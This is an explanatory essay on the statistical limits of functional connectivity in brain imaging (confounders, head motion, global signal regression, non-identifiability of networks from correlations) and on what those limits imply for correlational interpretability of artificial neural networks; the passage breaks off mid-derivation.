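# What functional connectivity controversies in neuroscience imply for correlational interpretability of AI

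## Functional connectivity and correlational interpretability: the basic terms

Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activity of two brain regions over time. Most studies measure it as a correlation between signals from a brain scanner. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have used such correlations to draw networks of the living human brain and to compare patients with healthy people. They have argued for about as long over what the networks show.

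Researchers now apply much the same methods to artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators. Correlational interpretability is the attempt to explain an artificial network from statistics of its recorded activity, without changing that activity. Researchers can record and alter far more of an artificial network than of a brain, so a serious criticism of one field may matter little in the other.

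### What fMRI measures

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects a magnetic effect of oxygen in the blood rather than the firing of neurons. When neurons in one spot become more active, the vessels there supply more oxygenated blood than the tissue uses, and the signal rises, typically by less than one percent. According to Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, the signal peaks about four to six seconds after the neural activity and returns to baseline after 12 to 20 seconds, whereas a single neuron fires in about a thousandth of a second. Each value in the scan belongs to a voxel, a small cube of tissue that contains a great many neurons.

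Logothetis (2008), in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, calls the fMRI signal a surrogate for the activity of large groups of neurons. He describes recordings from monkeys in which the blood response was undiminished even where spiking was absent. Input was still arriving, and the signal seems to track an area's input and internal processing more closely than its output. The signal's link to oxygen use is also unsettled. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, reported that in about 40% of the voxels where a task changed the signal, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to the one the standard interpretation implies. But estimates of oxygen use in single voxels are noisy, and the true share may be much smaller.

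### From time series to a graph

To turn a scan into a graph, a researcher first divides the brain into regions, often between one hundred and four hundred of them, and averages the voxels in each, which gives one time series per region. The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation coefficient for every pair. If *x* stands for the signal, *i* and *j* for two regions and *k* for a time point, the coefficient is

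$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k (x_{ik}-\bar{x}_i)(x_{jk}-\bar{x}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_{ik}-\bar{x}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (x_{jk}-\bar{x}_j)^2}}$$

where a bar marks a region's average over time. The top of the fraction is large when both signals tend to stand above their averages at the same moments. The bottom cancels the size of the swings, so that *r* always lies between −1 and 1 and a faint signal can correlate perfectly with a strong one. As Jin, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Is Pearson’s correlation coefficient enough for functional connectivity in fMRI?*, point out, the coefficient captures only straight-line relations. If *y* is the square of *x*, and *x* swings evenly around zero, then *x* fixes *y* completely and yet *r* is zero.

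In a correlation graph, the nodes are regions and the edges are the correlations between them. A hundred regions give 4,950 edges, and many researchers drop the weak ones. They may keep the strongest 5, 10 or 20 percent, or every edge above a cutoff such as 0.3. They then either keep the strengths of the remaining edges or record only whether each edge exists. A node's degree is the number of its edges, or their summed strength. A hub is a node with an unusually high degree.

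These choices can greatly affect the resulting graph. In *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics*, Luppi, Gellersen and colleagues (2024) built graphs from the same scans in 768 ways. They varied how they divided the brain, how they measured and filtered the edges, and whether they first removed the global signal, which is the fMRI signal averaged over the whole brain at each moment. Two scans of the same healthy person should give similar graphs, but the two graphs differed more than five times as much under the worst pipelines as under the best. Most pipelines also failed at least one of the study's tests, such as detecting the effect of an anaesthetic. Some passed every test in every dataset, so the graphs aren't arbitrary, but a graph from a pipeline that hasn't been checked is probably unreliable.

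Methods for measuring functional connectivity are hard to check. In *Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain*, Liu, Luppi and colleagues (2025) note that functional connectivity is a statistical construct, not a physical thing, so it has no straightforward ground truth. They applied 239 statistics to the same recordings, including Pearson correlation, which is still the field's default. The resulting networks differed substantially, even in which regions were hubs. Without a straightforward ground truth, researchers rely on null models, which are comparison cases that lack the structure in question and so show what the method returns anyway. Sporns (2007), in *Brain connectivity*, describes a common null model that shuffles a graph's edges while keeping each node's degree the same.

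### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

The word "connectivity" causes part of the trouble because it suggests a physical link. Sporns separates three meanings of the word and credits the distinction to a 1994 paper by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. All three meanings also apply to artificial networks.

| Term | In a brain | In an artificial network | Has a direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
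| Structural connectivity | The physical wiring: synapses and fibre tracts | The weights | Yes |
| Functional connectivity | Statistical dependence between the activity of two regions | Statistical dependence between the activity of two units | No |
| Effective connectivity | The causal influence of one region on another, or an estimate of it | The causal influence of one unit on another, or an estimate of it | Yes |

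McIntosh (2010) traces the terms "functional" and "effective" to a 1987 paper by Aertsen and colleagues on simultaneous recordings from several individual neurons. Having two terms is useful in such recordings because two neurons in the visual system may fire together when a light flashes, although neither has any effect on the other.

Friston carried the terms over to brain imaging. Büchel and Friston, in *Interactions Among Neuronal Systems Assessed with Functional Neuroimaging*, define functional connectivity as "temporal correlations between spatially remote neurophysiological events" and stress that this leaves open how the correlations arise. Effective connectivity is "the influence one neuronal system exerts over another". In a whole brain, chemical signals that spread from deep structures to many regions at once can make activity in those regions correlate, as the flash of light does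 with two neurons. Such a cause is called a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate without either causing the other. Variation common to many regions, whatever its source, is called a shared component.

The words "or an estimate of it" in the table matter because effective connectivity can be estimated without intervening on the brain. In the simplest model that Büchel and Friston present, the signal in a target region is a weighted sum of the signals in other regions, plus an error. Each weight counts as the effective connectivity from a source to the target and is estimated by ordinary regression on recorded data. The weights can be interpreted causally only if the assumed connections are right and the model includes every important region.

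Resting-state research, now the most widespread kind of functional connectivity study, grew out of a short experiment from 1995. In *Functional connectivity in the motor cortex of resting human brain*, Biswal, Yetkin and colleagues (1995) located the regions of the cortex that became active when people moved their hands. They also scanned the resting brain, taking 512 images at intervals of 250 milliseconds. The signal in the movement regions drifted slowly, at less than one cycle every ten seconds, and the drifts were highly correlated, both within those regions and with other movement-related regions. Andy's Brain Book's *History of Functional Connectivity*, an online tutorial, reproduces the maps for rest and hand movement. The regions that correlated with the left motor cortex at rest overlap heavily with those that hand movement activated.

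The recording lasted just over two minutes, so even the fastest of these drifts completed only about a dozen cycles, and the 512 images provide far fewer than 512 independent observations. Biswal and colleagues concluded that the correlation was a manifestation of functional connectivity. By Friston's definition, that is close to a tautology, because functional connectivity is the correlation itself. The substantial claim is that correlations at rest pick out a system that works together during a task. The overlap of the two maps is good evidence for that claim, but it is no evidence about which region drives which.

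In *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation*, Reid, Headley, Biswal and colleagues (2019) argue that the statistical definition of functional connectivity confuses a method with what the method is supposed to find. They propose that the term should mean causal interaction between neural entities, though at least one of them would rather drop it altogether. Their definition surely describes what researchers are looking for, but the older one is safer for weighing evidence. Under the new definition, calling a correlation "functional connectivity" would imply a causal interaction before anyone had shown that there was one.

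### Units, tokens and the residual stream

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. It runs in layers, each of which takes in one list of numbers and puts out another. A unit (some papers say "neuron") is one position in such a list, and its activation is its value for a given input. In the textbook case, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and only the activations change from input to input.

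Most large language models, which are networks that learn to predict text, share a design called the transformer. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result back:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + what the layer computed

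This step doesn't erase what earlier layers wrote, though a later layer can cancel it by adding its opposite. A layer can also use the streams of earlier tokens when it processes a token. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at each token into a prediction of the next token.

This arrangement makes it easy to use the neuroscientists' method, with tokens in place of time points. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do so explicitly in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*. They feed a model a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, record every unit of a layer at every token, treat each unit's values as a time series, and apply the Pearson formula above to each pair of units. This produces a table of about 0.6 million correlations for Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768 units per layer, and over 26 million for Qwen2.5-14B, which has 5,120 units per layer. For models of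 that size, they drop the weak edges, as brain researchers do.

However, tokens do not quite correspond to moments in time. When the text already exists, the computer can process all of its tokens in parallel, so their order is that of the words, not of events in the machine. The recording is also far better than any brain scan, because a researcher can read the exact numbers that the next layer will use instead of inferring activity from blood flow.

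Correlation graphs are a recent tool of correlational interpretability. Probes, an older tool, are simple models that learn to predict some property of the input or output from activations. Zheng and colleagues trained probes to predict the release year of artworks and the latitude and longitude of places from a model's response to texts about them. Researchers use similarity measures to compare two sets of activations, say from two layers or two networks, and test whether inputs with similar activations in one also have similar activations in the other. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to reconstruct recorded activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers then look for directions that each represent one recognisable property of the input, such as a language or a topic, and call these directions features.

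### Seeing and doing

All of these tools work on activity that the network produced by itself. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes this kind of observation, which he calls *seeing*, from intervention, or *doing*. In his notation, P(B | A) is the probability of B among the cases where one observes A, and P(B | do(A)) is the probability of B when someone makes A happen.

Two units can be perfectly correlated even if neither influences the other. Suppose that unit C is on for half of all inputs, and that units A and B each copy C. Then B is on whenever A is on, so P(B on | A on) is 1. If we force A on regardless of the input, B still copies C, so P(B on | do(A on)) is one half, the same as if we had left A alone.

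An intervention sets a region's or unit's activity from outside to observe what changes. In artificial networks, the most common kinds are ablation, which removes a unit's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average, and activation patching, which replaces an activation with one recorded on a different input. Neuroscientists also intervene; Sporns mentions sending magnetic pulses through the skull and recording how the rest of the brain responds. Reid and colleagues define the cause of a neural event as an earlier event that had to occur for the later one to be observed. Identifying a cause in this sense requires comparing the same moment of brain activity with and without the earlier event, but neuroscientists cannot replay that moment. With an artificial network, anyone who has the weights can run the same input again, change one number and compare the results.

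Researchers still use correlations in artificial networks mainly because they take less computation than interventions. A single pass through a text yields a correlation for every pair of units in a layer, about 13 million pairs in a layer of 5,120 units, whereas intervening on units one by one takes a separate run for each. So researchers compute the correlations first, and often don't go on to test them by intervention.

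Reid and colleagues explain that a significant correlation between two brain regions at rest, even after a researcher has dealt with confounds such as head motion, shows only that the regions interact, directly or through others and in an unknown direction, that they share interactions with other regions, or both. Artificial networks have no head motion, and researchers can inspect their wiring. The question is what researchers can conclude when the activity of two units in such a network is correlated.

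## Why a correlation does not reveal a connection

Different networks can produce exactly the same correlations. Even if researchers could record a network for as long as they liked, with no measurement error, they could not work out its connections from the correlations alone. *Resting-State fMRI and the Risk of Overinterpretation* makes this point about brain scans and warns that a large sample can hide the problem, because strong statistical evidence for a correlation does not make its meaning any clearer.

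### One set of correlations, many networks

Take a network of *n* units whose activities form a list *x*. A table *W* holds the connection strengths: the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the direct influence of unit *j* on unit *i*, and no unit acts on itself. Each unit also receives a random disturbance, independent of all the others, and these form a list *e*. Büchel and Friston's model of a target region, a weighted sum plus an error, then applies to every unit at once:

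$$x = Wx + e$$

Solving for *x* gives $x = (I-W)^{-1}e$, where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1.

The covariance of two units is the average product of their deviations from their means, and a unit's variance is its covariance with itself. Dividing a covariance by the square roots of the two variances gives the Pearson correlation. For this network, the table of all covariances is

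$$\Sigma = (I-W)^{-1} D\,(I-W)^{-T}$$

where *D* has the variances of the disturbances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and −*T* marks an inverse with its rows and columns swapped. If the connections are not too strong, $(I-W)^{-1}$ equals $I + W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots$, in which *W* stands for direct connections, *W*² for routes through one intermediate unit, and so on. So a single covariance adds up contributions from every route between two units and from every unit upstream of both.

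Computing Σ from *W* is easy, but recovering *W* from Σ is impossible without further assumptions because there are more unknowns than equations. Σ is symmetric, so its distinct entries give *n*(*n* + 1)/2 equations, while *W* and *D* together have *n*² unknowns. For 100 brain regions, that is 5,050 equations for 10,000 unknowns.

Two units are enough to see this happen. Each row of the table below describes a different network.

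| Influence of *x* on *y* | Influence of *y* on *x* | Variance of *x*'s disturbance | Variance of *y*'s disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/9 | 5/4 |

In the first network *x* drives *y*, in the second *y* drives *x*, and in the third they drive each other. In all three, *x* has variance 1, *y* has variance 2, and the correlation is 0.71. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, the covariances determine everything else about the data, so no statistic could distinguish these networks.

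Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Distribution Equivalence and Structure Learning for Cyclic and Acyclic Directed Graphs*, describe the whole family of networks that generate the same covariances. If each row of *I* − *W* is divided by the standard deviation of that unit's disturbance, the resulting matrix can be rotated by any angle in any plane without changing the covariances, but the rotated matrix generally describes another network. Even which units are linked can be ambiguous. *Characteristic Imsets for Cyclic Linear Causal Models and the Chickering Ideal* (2025) includes two graphs that connect different pairs of units but can generate the same covariances. Forbidding feedback loops, which are abundant in the brain, shrinks the family, but the networks in the first two rows of the table have no loops and remain indistinguishable.

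### Common causes and common effects

A third variable makes matters worse. Let *z* drive both *x* and *y*, and let *x* also act on *y* with strength *c*:

$$x = 2z + e_1, \qquad y = 2z + cx + e_2$$

Here *z*, *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent and have variance 1. The covariance of *x* and *y* is 4 + 5*c*, where the 4 comes from *z* and the 5*c* comes from the connection.

| *c* | Effect of *x* on *y* | Correlation of *x* and *y* | Partial correlation, given *z* |
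|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.80 | 0 |
| −0.5 | inhibits | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| −0.8 | inhibits more strongly | 0 | −0.62 |

A researcher who records only *x* and *y* would misjudge the connection in every row. The correlation is strongest in the row with no connection. When *c* = −0.5, the correlation is positive even though directly raising *x* would lower *y*. When *c* = −0.8, the connection is strong but the correlation is zero.

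The last column shows the usual remedy, the partial correlation, which removes from *x* and *y* whatever *z* predicts and correlates what remains. This leaves *e*₁ from *x* and *ce*₁ + *e*₂ from *y*, so the result is zero when *c* is zero and otherwise has the sign of *c*, which is the right answer in every row.

But this works only if someone has recorded *z* accurately. If the recording contains as much noise as signal, then in the first row, where there is no connection, the partial correlation is still 0.67, compared with an ordinary correlation of 0.8.

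Correcting for some confounders but not others can also make a correlation more misleading. Reid and colleagues hold that accounting for recorded confounders improves causal inference even when others remain unrecorded. That may usually be true, but it isn't always. Suppose that *x* and *y* have no connection, but one confounder pushes them in the same direction and a second pushes them in opposite directions with equal force. Their correlation is correctly zero. With the strengths used above, correcting for only the first confounder changes it to −0.8.

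Partial correlation can also produce an edge between two unconnected units. Suppose *x* and *y* are independent and both drive a third unit *w*, which makes *w* a common effect, or collider. If *w* = *x* + *y* + *e*₃, then for a given value of *w*, a high *x* suggests a low *y*. When *x*, *y* and *e*₃ each have variance 1, the partial correlation of *x* and *y* given *w* is −0.5. Brain researchers can make this mistake without intending to, because they commonly compute the partial correlation of two regions given all the others, which include any common effects that the scanner recorded.

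Reid and colleagues suggest dropping any edge that appears in the partial correlations but not in the ordinary ones. They say that in a network of three nodes, this pattern identifies the collider, because no other graph could have produced it. But in the last row of the table, *x* and *y* have no ordinary correlation and a strong partial one, so this repair would delete a real connection and reverse both arrows from *z*. A network in which *x* and *y* are independent and *z* = 0.4*x* + 0.22*y* plus a small disturbance yields the same covariances.

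This example violates faithfulness, the assumption that whenever two variables are independent in the data, the graph's structure is the reason. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gives cancelling effects along different paths as the classical violation. The effects cancel exactly only if *c* is −0.8, which would be quite a coincidence. But real data are finite, so approximate cancellation can be enough to hide the connection. With 500 independent observations, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.09 to differ significantly from zero by the usual test, and any *c* between −0.75 and −0.85 produces a weaker correlation than that.

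### The neurons nobody recorded

Brain recordings usually leave out *z*. Mehler and Kording (2018) base their case against reading causes into correlations mainly on this omission in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*. Even a large recording from single neurons captures only a few hundred of them, and each receives input from very many others. Mehler and Kording see no reason to think the recorded neurons matter more than the rest, so they expect the confounding signal to be orders of magnitude larger than the signal of interest. A single unrecorded neuron could produce any joint pattern of activity in two recorded ones.

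Their formal version uses a linear network again, this time with explicit time steps. All *N* neurons follow $x_t = Ax_{t-1} + \text{noise}$, and the researcher records only *K* signals, each a weighted sum of neurons, $y_t = Mx_t$. The correlation between the recorded signals at one moment and the next is then

$$R = MAVM^{T}$$

where *V* is the covariance of all the neurons. *R* has *K*² entries and *A* has *N*², which leaves *N*² − *K*² dimensions of networks that fit the recording perfectly. With 10 signals from a mere 1,000 neurons, that is 999,900 dimensions. Scanning more people doesn't reduce the number.

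They also show that a hidden brain state can flip the sign of a correlation, a case of Simpson's paradox. Imagine two levels of attention. In one, neuron A is very active and neuron B is quiet; in the other, the reverse is true. Within each state, A excites B, so the two correlate positively. Someone who pools the recordings without knowing about the states finds a negative correlation and concludes that A inhibits B.

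One objection is that fMRI researchers care about regions rather than neurons, and that causes can exist at that level too, just as temperature and pressure can be understood without tracking gas molecules. Mehler and Kording reply that molecules collide with whichever others are nearby, whereas a neuron has largely fixed partners, so averages over neurons need not obey laws of their own. This leaves the question open, as they partly admit, but it means that anyone who wants to treat a region as a single cause has to justify doing so. They apply the same criticism to methods with more causal-sounding names, such as Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling. Their examples of misleading language include a 2008 paper that Kording co-wrote.

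Mehler and Kording mention an exception that makes the situation less hopeless than the count of dimensions suggests. If recordings are fast and connections are sparse, a neuron's direct effect on another arrives before any signal could have taken an indirect route. *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (Wakhloo and Mizera, 2026) has since turned this idea into a theorem for a wide class of networks. Its covariance formula has the same form as the one above, but with a separate value for each frequency. At high frequencies, the effects of indirect routes and shared outside input fade, leaving mostly the direct connections. Because a spike takes time to reach the next neuron, the order of events then separates A's effect on B from B's effect on A.

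They tested the method on a simulated network of 1,000 neurons, using 5.6 hours of activity from only 200 of them. The estimated and true connection strengths correlated at 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory ones, so missing neurons don't always ruin the inference. But Mehler and Kording cite a simulation in which leaving out 20 percent of the neurons cut the quality of the reconstruction from 100 to 70 percent, on a measure where guessing would score 50.

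This does not help fMRI, however, because the test used frequencies from about 8 to 500 cycles per second, while the blood response that fMRI measures takes seconds to peak. The theorem also requires a network in a steady state whose neurons fire asynchronously.

### What a correlation can still do

Reid and colleagues accept most of the logic but draw a milder conclusion. They consider a measure useful if it narrows the set of plausible causal models, even if many remain. A consistent correlation between two regions makes some causal interaction between them more likely. An absent correlation can be more informative. If two regions correlate with a third but not with each other, the third is probably a common effect of the other two. They compare this approach to how biologists built the theory of evolution from pieces of evidence that were mostly ambiguous on their own.

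How strongly a correlation suggests a direct connection depends on how often unconnected regions also correlate. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of pairs are directly connected and that 90 percent of those pairs show a clear correlation. If only 5 percent of unconnected pairs also show one, a clear correlation raises the chance of a connection from 5 to 49 percent. If 45 percent of unconnected pairs do, the chance rises only to about 10 percent. Reid and colleagues are right that this is progress in both cases. Mehler and Kording in effect expect the brain to be like the second case or worse, and that seems the safer expectation for ordinary correlations, since they also spread along chains of regions.

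Philosophers have debated a separate question, whether a correlation graph can explain anything. Carl Craver argued in 2016 that it cannot, because "the nodes aren't working parts, and the edges are only correlations." Kostić and Khalifa, in *Does Functional Connectivity Explain?*, call this the Wrong Stuff Objection and reject it. They grant, for the sake of argument, that every explanation must be causal or mechanistic, but they deny that each edge must be a causal relation. For example, the coincidence of high winds and dry conditions helps explain a wildfire, even if neither causes the other. Similarly, a property of a whole correlation graph could be part of an explanation.

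One of Kostić and Khalifa's examples is the capacity to work out what other people believe. Activity in certain brain regions is strongly correlated, both at rest and during tasks that need this capacity, and the correlations tend to be weaker in people who are bad at such tasks. Kostić and Khalifa conclude that the regions jointly perform the function, but state that they need not influence each other.

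Kostić and Khalifa's other main example, a 2019 study of epilepsy by Helling, Petkov and Kalitzin, comes closer to a causal claim. The researchers measured the average correlation between signals from scalp electrodes in patients who were starting or tapering off a drug. The average fell in patients who responded well to treatment and rose in those who responded badly. Kostić and Khalifa interpret a high average as excessive synchrony in the brain and treat the drug as an intervention on that synchrony.

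But a drug changes much else besides synchrony. If it calms neurons generally, it could reduce both the synchrony and the seizures, just as *z* drives both *x* and *y*. In computer simulations by Helling and colleagues, the link between synchrony and seizures held whether they varied the strength of the connections or a property of the local tissue. This shows the link is robust, but each of those factors could still be a common cause. Kostić and Khalifa have a good case that correlation graphs can figure in explanations, but that doesn't justify treating a particular edge as a connection.

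### When every unit is recorded

Mehler and Kording's main objection disappears in an artificial network, because a researcher can record every unit and none has to stay hidden. They say that many of the methods they criticise make more sense for exhaustively recorded systems, such as microprocessors, but they expect the problem to remain very hard at scale.

In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, Das and Fiete tested methods for inferring connections from activity in circuits whose units feed back on each other. Even sophisticated methods, given large amounts of data from every neuron, inferred connections between neurons that were strongly correlated but not connected. This happened when the model behind the method differed from the circuit's true dynamics, as it inevitably does for real circuits. In an artificial network, the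 researcher knows the true equations, so at least this source of error is avoidable.

The input is a bigger problem because it is a common cause of activity in every unit of the network. A unit that responds to French articles and another that responds to accented letters will correlate over any collection of texts that is partly in French, even if no path connects them. The choice of texts can also produce Simpson's paradox. Two units might correlate positively within prose and within code, but negatively over a mixture of the two.

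Some graphs, such as those that Zheng and colleagues build, cover a single layer. The units of a layer receive their values from earlier layers and do not feed each other, so *c* in the example above is zero for every pair. Every edge in such a graph reflects something upstream, whether a property of the text or an earlier unit. The graph therefore cannot be a map of connections within the layer, though it may well show which units respond to the same things.

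We can record a language model's entire input, unlike a brain's many influences, and remove its effect as we would for *z*, but this leaves no variation in the activations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a neural network as a causal model whose only outside source of variation is the input. Once the input is fixed, so is every activation. (A chatbot's replies vary because the program picks each token partly at random, but it does so after the last layer, and the token then becomes part of the next input.) In the linear model, this means that the entries of *D* are zero for every unit that isn't part of the input.

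Without the disturbances in the three-variable example, *x* equals 2*z* and *y* equals (2 + 2*c*)*z*. For any *c* above −1, *x* and *y* then correlate perfectly, whether *x* excites *y*, inhibits it or has no effect on it. The partial correlation given *z* is undefined (zero divided by zero), because *z* predicts both variables exactly and leaves nothing to correlate. In the original example, the independent disturbances made it possible to detect *c*.

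The same difficulty affects causal discovery, a family of methods for inferring a causal graph from observations alone. Many of these methods rely on faithfulness, which a deterministic relation always violates, according to *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* by Li, Dai and colleagues. Suppose that X causes Y and Y causes Z, and that X fixes Y completely. Given X, Y is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes what the PC algorithm, a standard method, does in this case. The algorithm deletes the link between two variables whenever it finds that they are independent given some others. It therefore deletes the link between Y and Z, which are independent given X, and the link between X and Z, which are independent given Y, leaving Z connected to nothing.

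These results concern causal discovery in general, so applying them to an AI model requires a small inference. If X is the input, Y a hidden layer and Z the output, the algorithm would report that the output depends on neither the input nor the hidden layer.

Li and colleagues offer a partial remedy by searching all possible graphs for the sparsest one that fits. Under certain assumptions, this narrows the candidates to the right graph and its equivalents, which may differ in the direction of some arrows. But an exhaustive search is feasible only for small graphs. Their faster version limits the exhaustive search to the deterministic variables and their neighbours, but in a neural network that would include every variable.

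A real network is less extreme than this example. Its units respond in non-linear ways to many properties of a text, and two units rarely correlate perfectly. A property that affects *x* and reaches *y* only through *x* could even serve as *e*₁ and reveal *c* again. However, it would also have to be independent of every other property that affects *y*. Properties of text are seldom independent, since topic, style, language and grammar are all correlated, and no one has a complete list of them. A researcher would have to argue in each case that a property meets these conditions.

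Some connections can still be recovered from observation. *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (2026) estimates the weights of a simulated circuit by regressing the activity at each moment on the activity just before. The solution is unique if every pair of neurons appears together in at least one recording session and the covariance matrix is invertible. A researcher could run the same regression from one layer of an artificial network to the next. Recording every unit meets the first condition, and the second holds unless some unit's activation is a fixed weighted sum of the others'. But this would only recover weights that the researcher could have read from the model's file.

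Even a complete recording is only observational evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) places activation logging and probing on the lowest rung of Pearl's causal ladder, association, and Mehler and Kording put functional connectivity on the same rung. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) states that deterministic variables can be identified only with data from interventions. Das and Fiete likewise found it promising to inject strong noise into a circuit or push it far from its usual state, either of which takes a few lines of code in an artificial network.

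## Head motion and the global signal in brain scans

Head motion is the best-documented confounder in brain scanning. Nobody lies perfectly still in a scanner, and when the head moves, the signal changes in many voxels at once. Researchers had long corrected for this by realigning the images and then subtracting the part of the signal that the estimated movements could predict. In early 2012, three groups reported that these corrections left enough motion-related signal to distort correlations throughout the brain.

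### Head motion

*Spurious but systematic correlations in functional connectivity MRI networks* (Power and colleagues, 2012) found that head movement lowered many correlations between distant brain regions and raised many between neighbouring ones. *The influence of head motion on intrinsic functional connectivity MRI* (Van Dijk, Sabuncu and Buckner, 2012) found the same pattern in 1,000 healthy young adults. It suggests that movement blurs the image, which makes neighbouring voxels more alike and dilutes the specific signals that distant regions share. The correlation between the left and right motor cortex rose slightly despite the distance between them, perhaps because the two sides of the head move symmetrically.

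Van Dijk and colleagues sorted their volunteers into ten groups of 100 by how far the head moved, on average, from one image to the next. Groups five and six differed by only 0.004 mm (0.044 against 0.048). Yet a map of the difference in their correlations resembled the default network, a set of brain regions that are more active at rest than during most tasks. Someone who didn't know that the groups differed in movement could have mistaken the map for a discovery about the brain.

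Motion accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation between people in the strength of the default network, but the groups researchers want to compare often differ in motion. Children move more than adults, older adults more than younger ones, and patients more than healthy people. A larger sample doesn't help, because it makes a small bias easier to mistake for a finding. The artefact can also replicate in a second scan, because people who moved a lot on one day tended to do so on another (the correlation was 0.57).

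Van Dijk and colleagues reexamined a 2007 study from their own laboratory that had reported weaker connectivity in older adults. The older adults had moved more. After a correction for motion, the correlation between age and the connectivity of one central pair of regions fell from 0.71 to 0.54 in size, so the effect shrank but survived. As a safeguard, the 2007 study had included a check that correlations within the visual system did not differ between the groups. This check would work only if motion affected all correlations alike. Because motion pushes short-range and long-range correlations in opposite directions, the check could not rule out an effect of motion.

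Power and colleagues proposed deleting the affected images, now often called scrubbing. The researcher estimates how far the head moved between successive images, discards those where the movement exceeds a threshold (0.2 millimetres is common), and computes the correlations from the rest. When Power and colleagues scrubbed their own scans of children, adolescents and adults, they modified their earlier conclusions about brain development. According to *Removing motion and physiological artifacts from intrinsic BOLD fluctuations*, researchers now consider one earlier finding about brain maturation to be an artefact of motion.

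That verdict does not apply to all research on development. Satterthwaite, Wolf and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of in-scanner head motion on multiple measures of functional connectivity*, found that after accounting for motion, connectivity within networks still increased with age in young people, though the relationship was substantially weaker. In *Data quality influences observed links* (2017), better data cleaning also substantially altered some links between connectivity and behaviour that other researchers had published.

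Ciric, Wolf and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking confound regression strategies for the control of motion artifact*, compared 12 corrections for head motion on scans of 193 young adults. They tested whether the strength of each edge in the correlation graph still varied with how much people had moved. They had already excluded anyone who moved a lot, so the results concern very small movements.

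| What the correction removes | Edges still related to motion |
|---|---|
| Six estimates of head movement | 82% |
| Those six and 18 terms derived from them | 79% |
| Average signals from white matter and from the fluid around the brain | 33% |
| Six movement estimates, the white matter and fluid signals, and the global signal | 4% |
| An expanded set of 36 terms, including the global signal, plus the worst images or spikes | Under 1% |

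The most common correction was therefore nearly useless by this test, and five of the six best methods removed the global signal. Ciric and colleagues think removing it works because head motion tends to lower the signal across the whole brain. But this removed more of the motion's effect from correlations between distant regions than from those between nearby regions, where the remaining effect was concentrated. Scrubbing reduced this imbalance but discarded images, which matters when a scan lasts six minutes and yields 124 of them.

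Ciric and colleagues acknowledge that the test has a weakness. If restless people really have different brains, a method that erases the difference will score well. They cite a 2014 study by Zeng and colleagues, which found distinctive connectivity in people who usually moved a lot, even in scans where they kept still.

### Breathing, heartbeat and arousal

Even when the head is perfectly still, anything that alters blood flow alters the fMRI signal, whether or not neurons are involved, because fMRI detects oxygen in the blood. Carbon dioxide widens blood vessels, so a change in breathing can affect the signal across the whole brain. *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons* (Gotts, Saad and colleagues, 2013) reports scans in which recordings of breathing and pulse accounted for roughly 10 to 20 percent of the signal's variance.

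The most extensive evidence comes from Bolt, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Widespread Autonomic Physiological Coupling Across the Brain-Body Axis*. Across six sets of resting scans, the global signal varied with breathing, heart rate, the tone of blood vessels in the skin, sweating, pupil width and electrical activity recorded from the scalp. A single deep breath raised the global signal after about four seconds, then lowered it to a minimum at around 14 seconds. Pressing a button in response to an occasional tone had a similar but smaller effect, as did brief arousals during sleep.

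Bolt and colleagues then tested whether carbon dioxide was responsible by holding it at each person's average level. The global signal's spatial pattern hardly changed (the maps with and without this control correlated at 0.95), and its share of the variance fell only from 28 to 25 percent. The journal version, *Autonomic physiological coupling of the global fMRI signal* (2025), concludes that carbon dioxide cannot fully explain the signal and that it is the signal that forms a substantial component of the body's arousal response.

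Some of this shared variation travels in the blood. *Correcting for Blood Arrival Time in Global Mean Regression* (Erdoğan, Tong and colleagues, 2016) describes slow oscillations that reach different parts of the brain at different times. They have about the same frequencies as the drifts that resting-state researchers study, so filtering by frequency cannot separate the two.

But the global signal is partly neural. Murphy and Fox (2017), in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression*, cite recordings from monkeys in which electrical activity at a single site correlated with the fMRI signal over nearly the entire cortex. They also cite experiments in which caffeine made people more alert and reduced their global signal. Drowsiness increases it. In *Multimodal state-dependent connectivity analysis of arousal and autonomic centers*, regions that regulate arousal correlated more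 strongly with the rest of the brain when people were drowsy. Correcting for breathing and heart rate reduced this difference but did not remove it. A change in alertness can therefore alter the whole graph through both neurons and blood vessels.

### Why removing the global signal creates negative correlations

Global signal regression subtracts from each region whatever the global signal predicts. Let $x_i(t)$ be the signal of region *i* at time *t*, with its average over time set to zero, and let $g(t)$ be the average of all *M* regions. What remains of region *i* is

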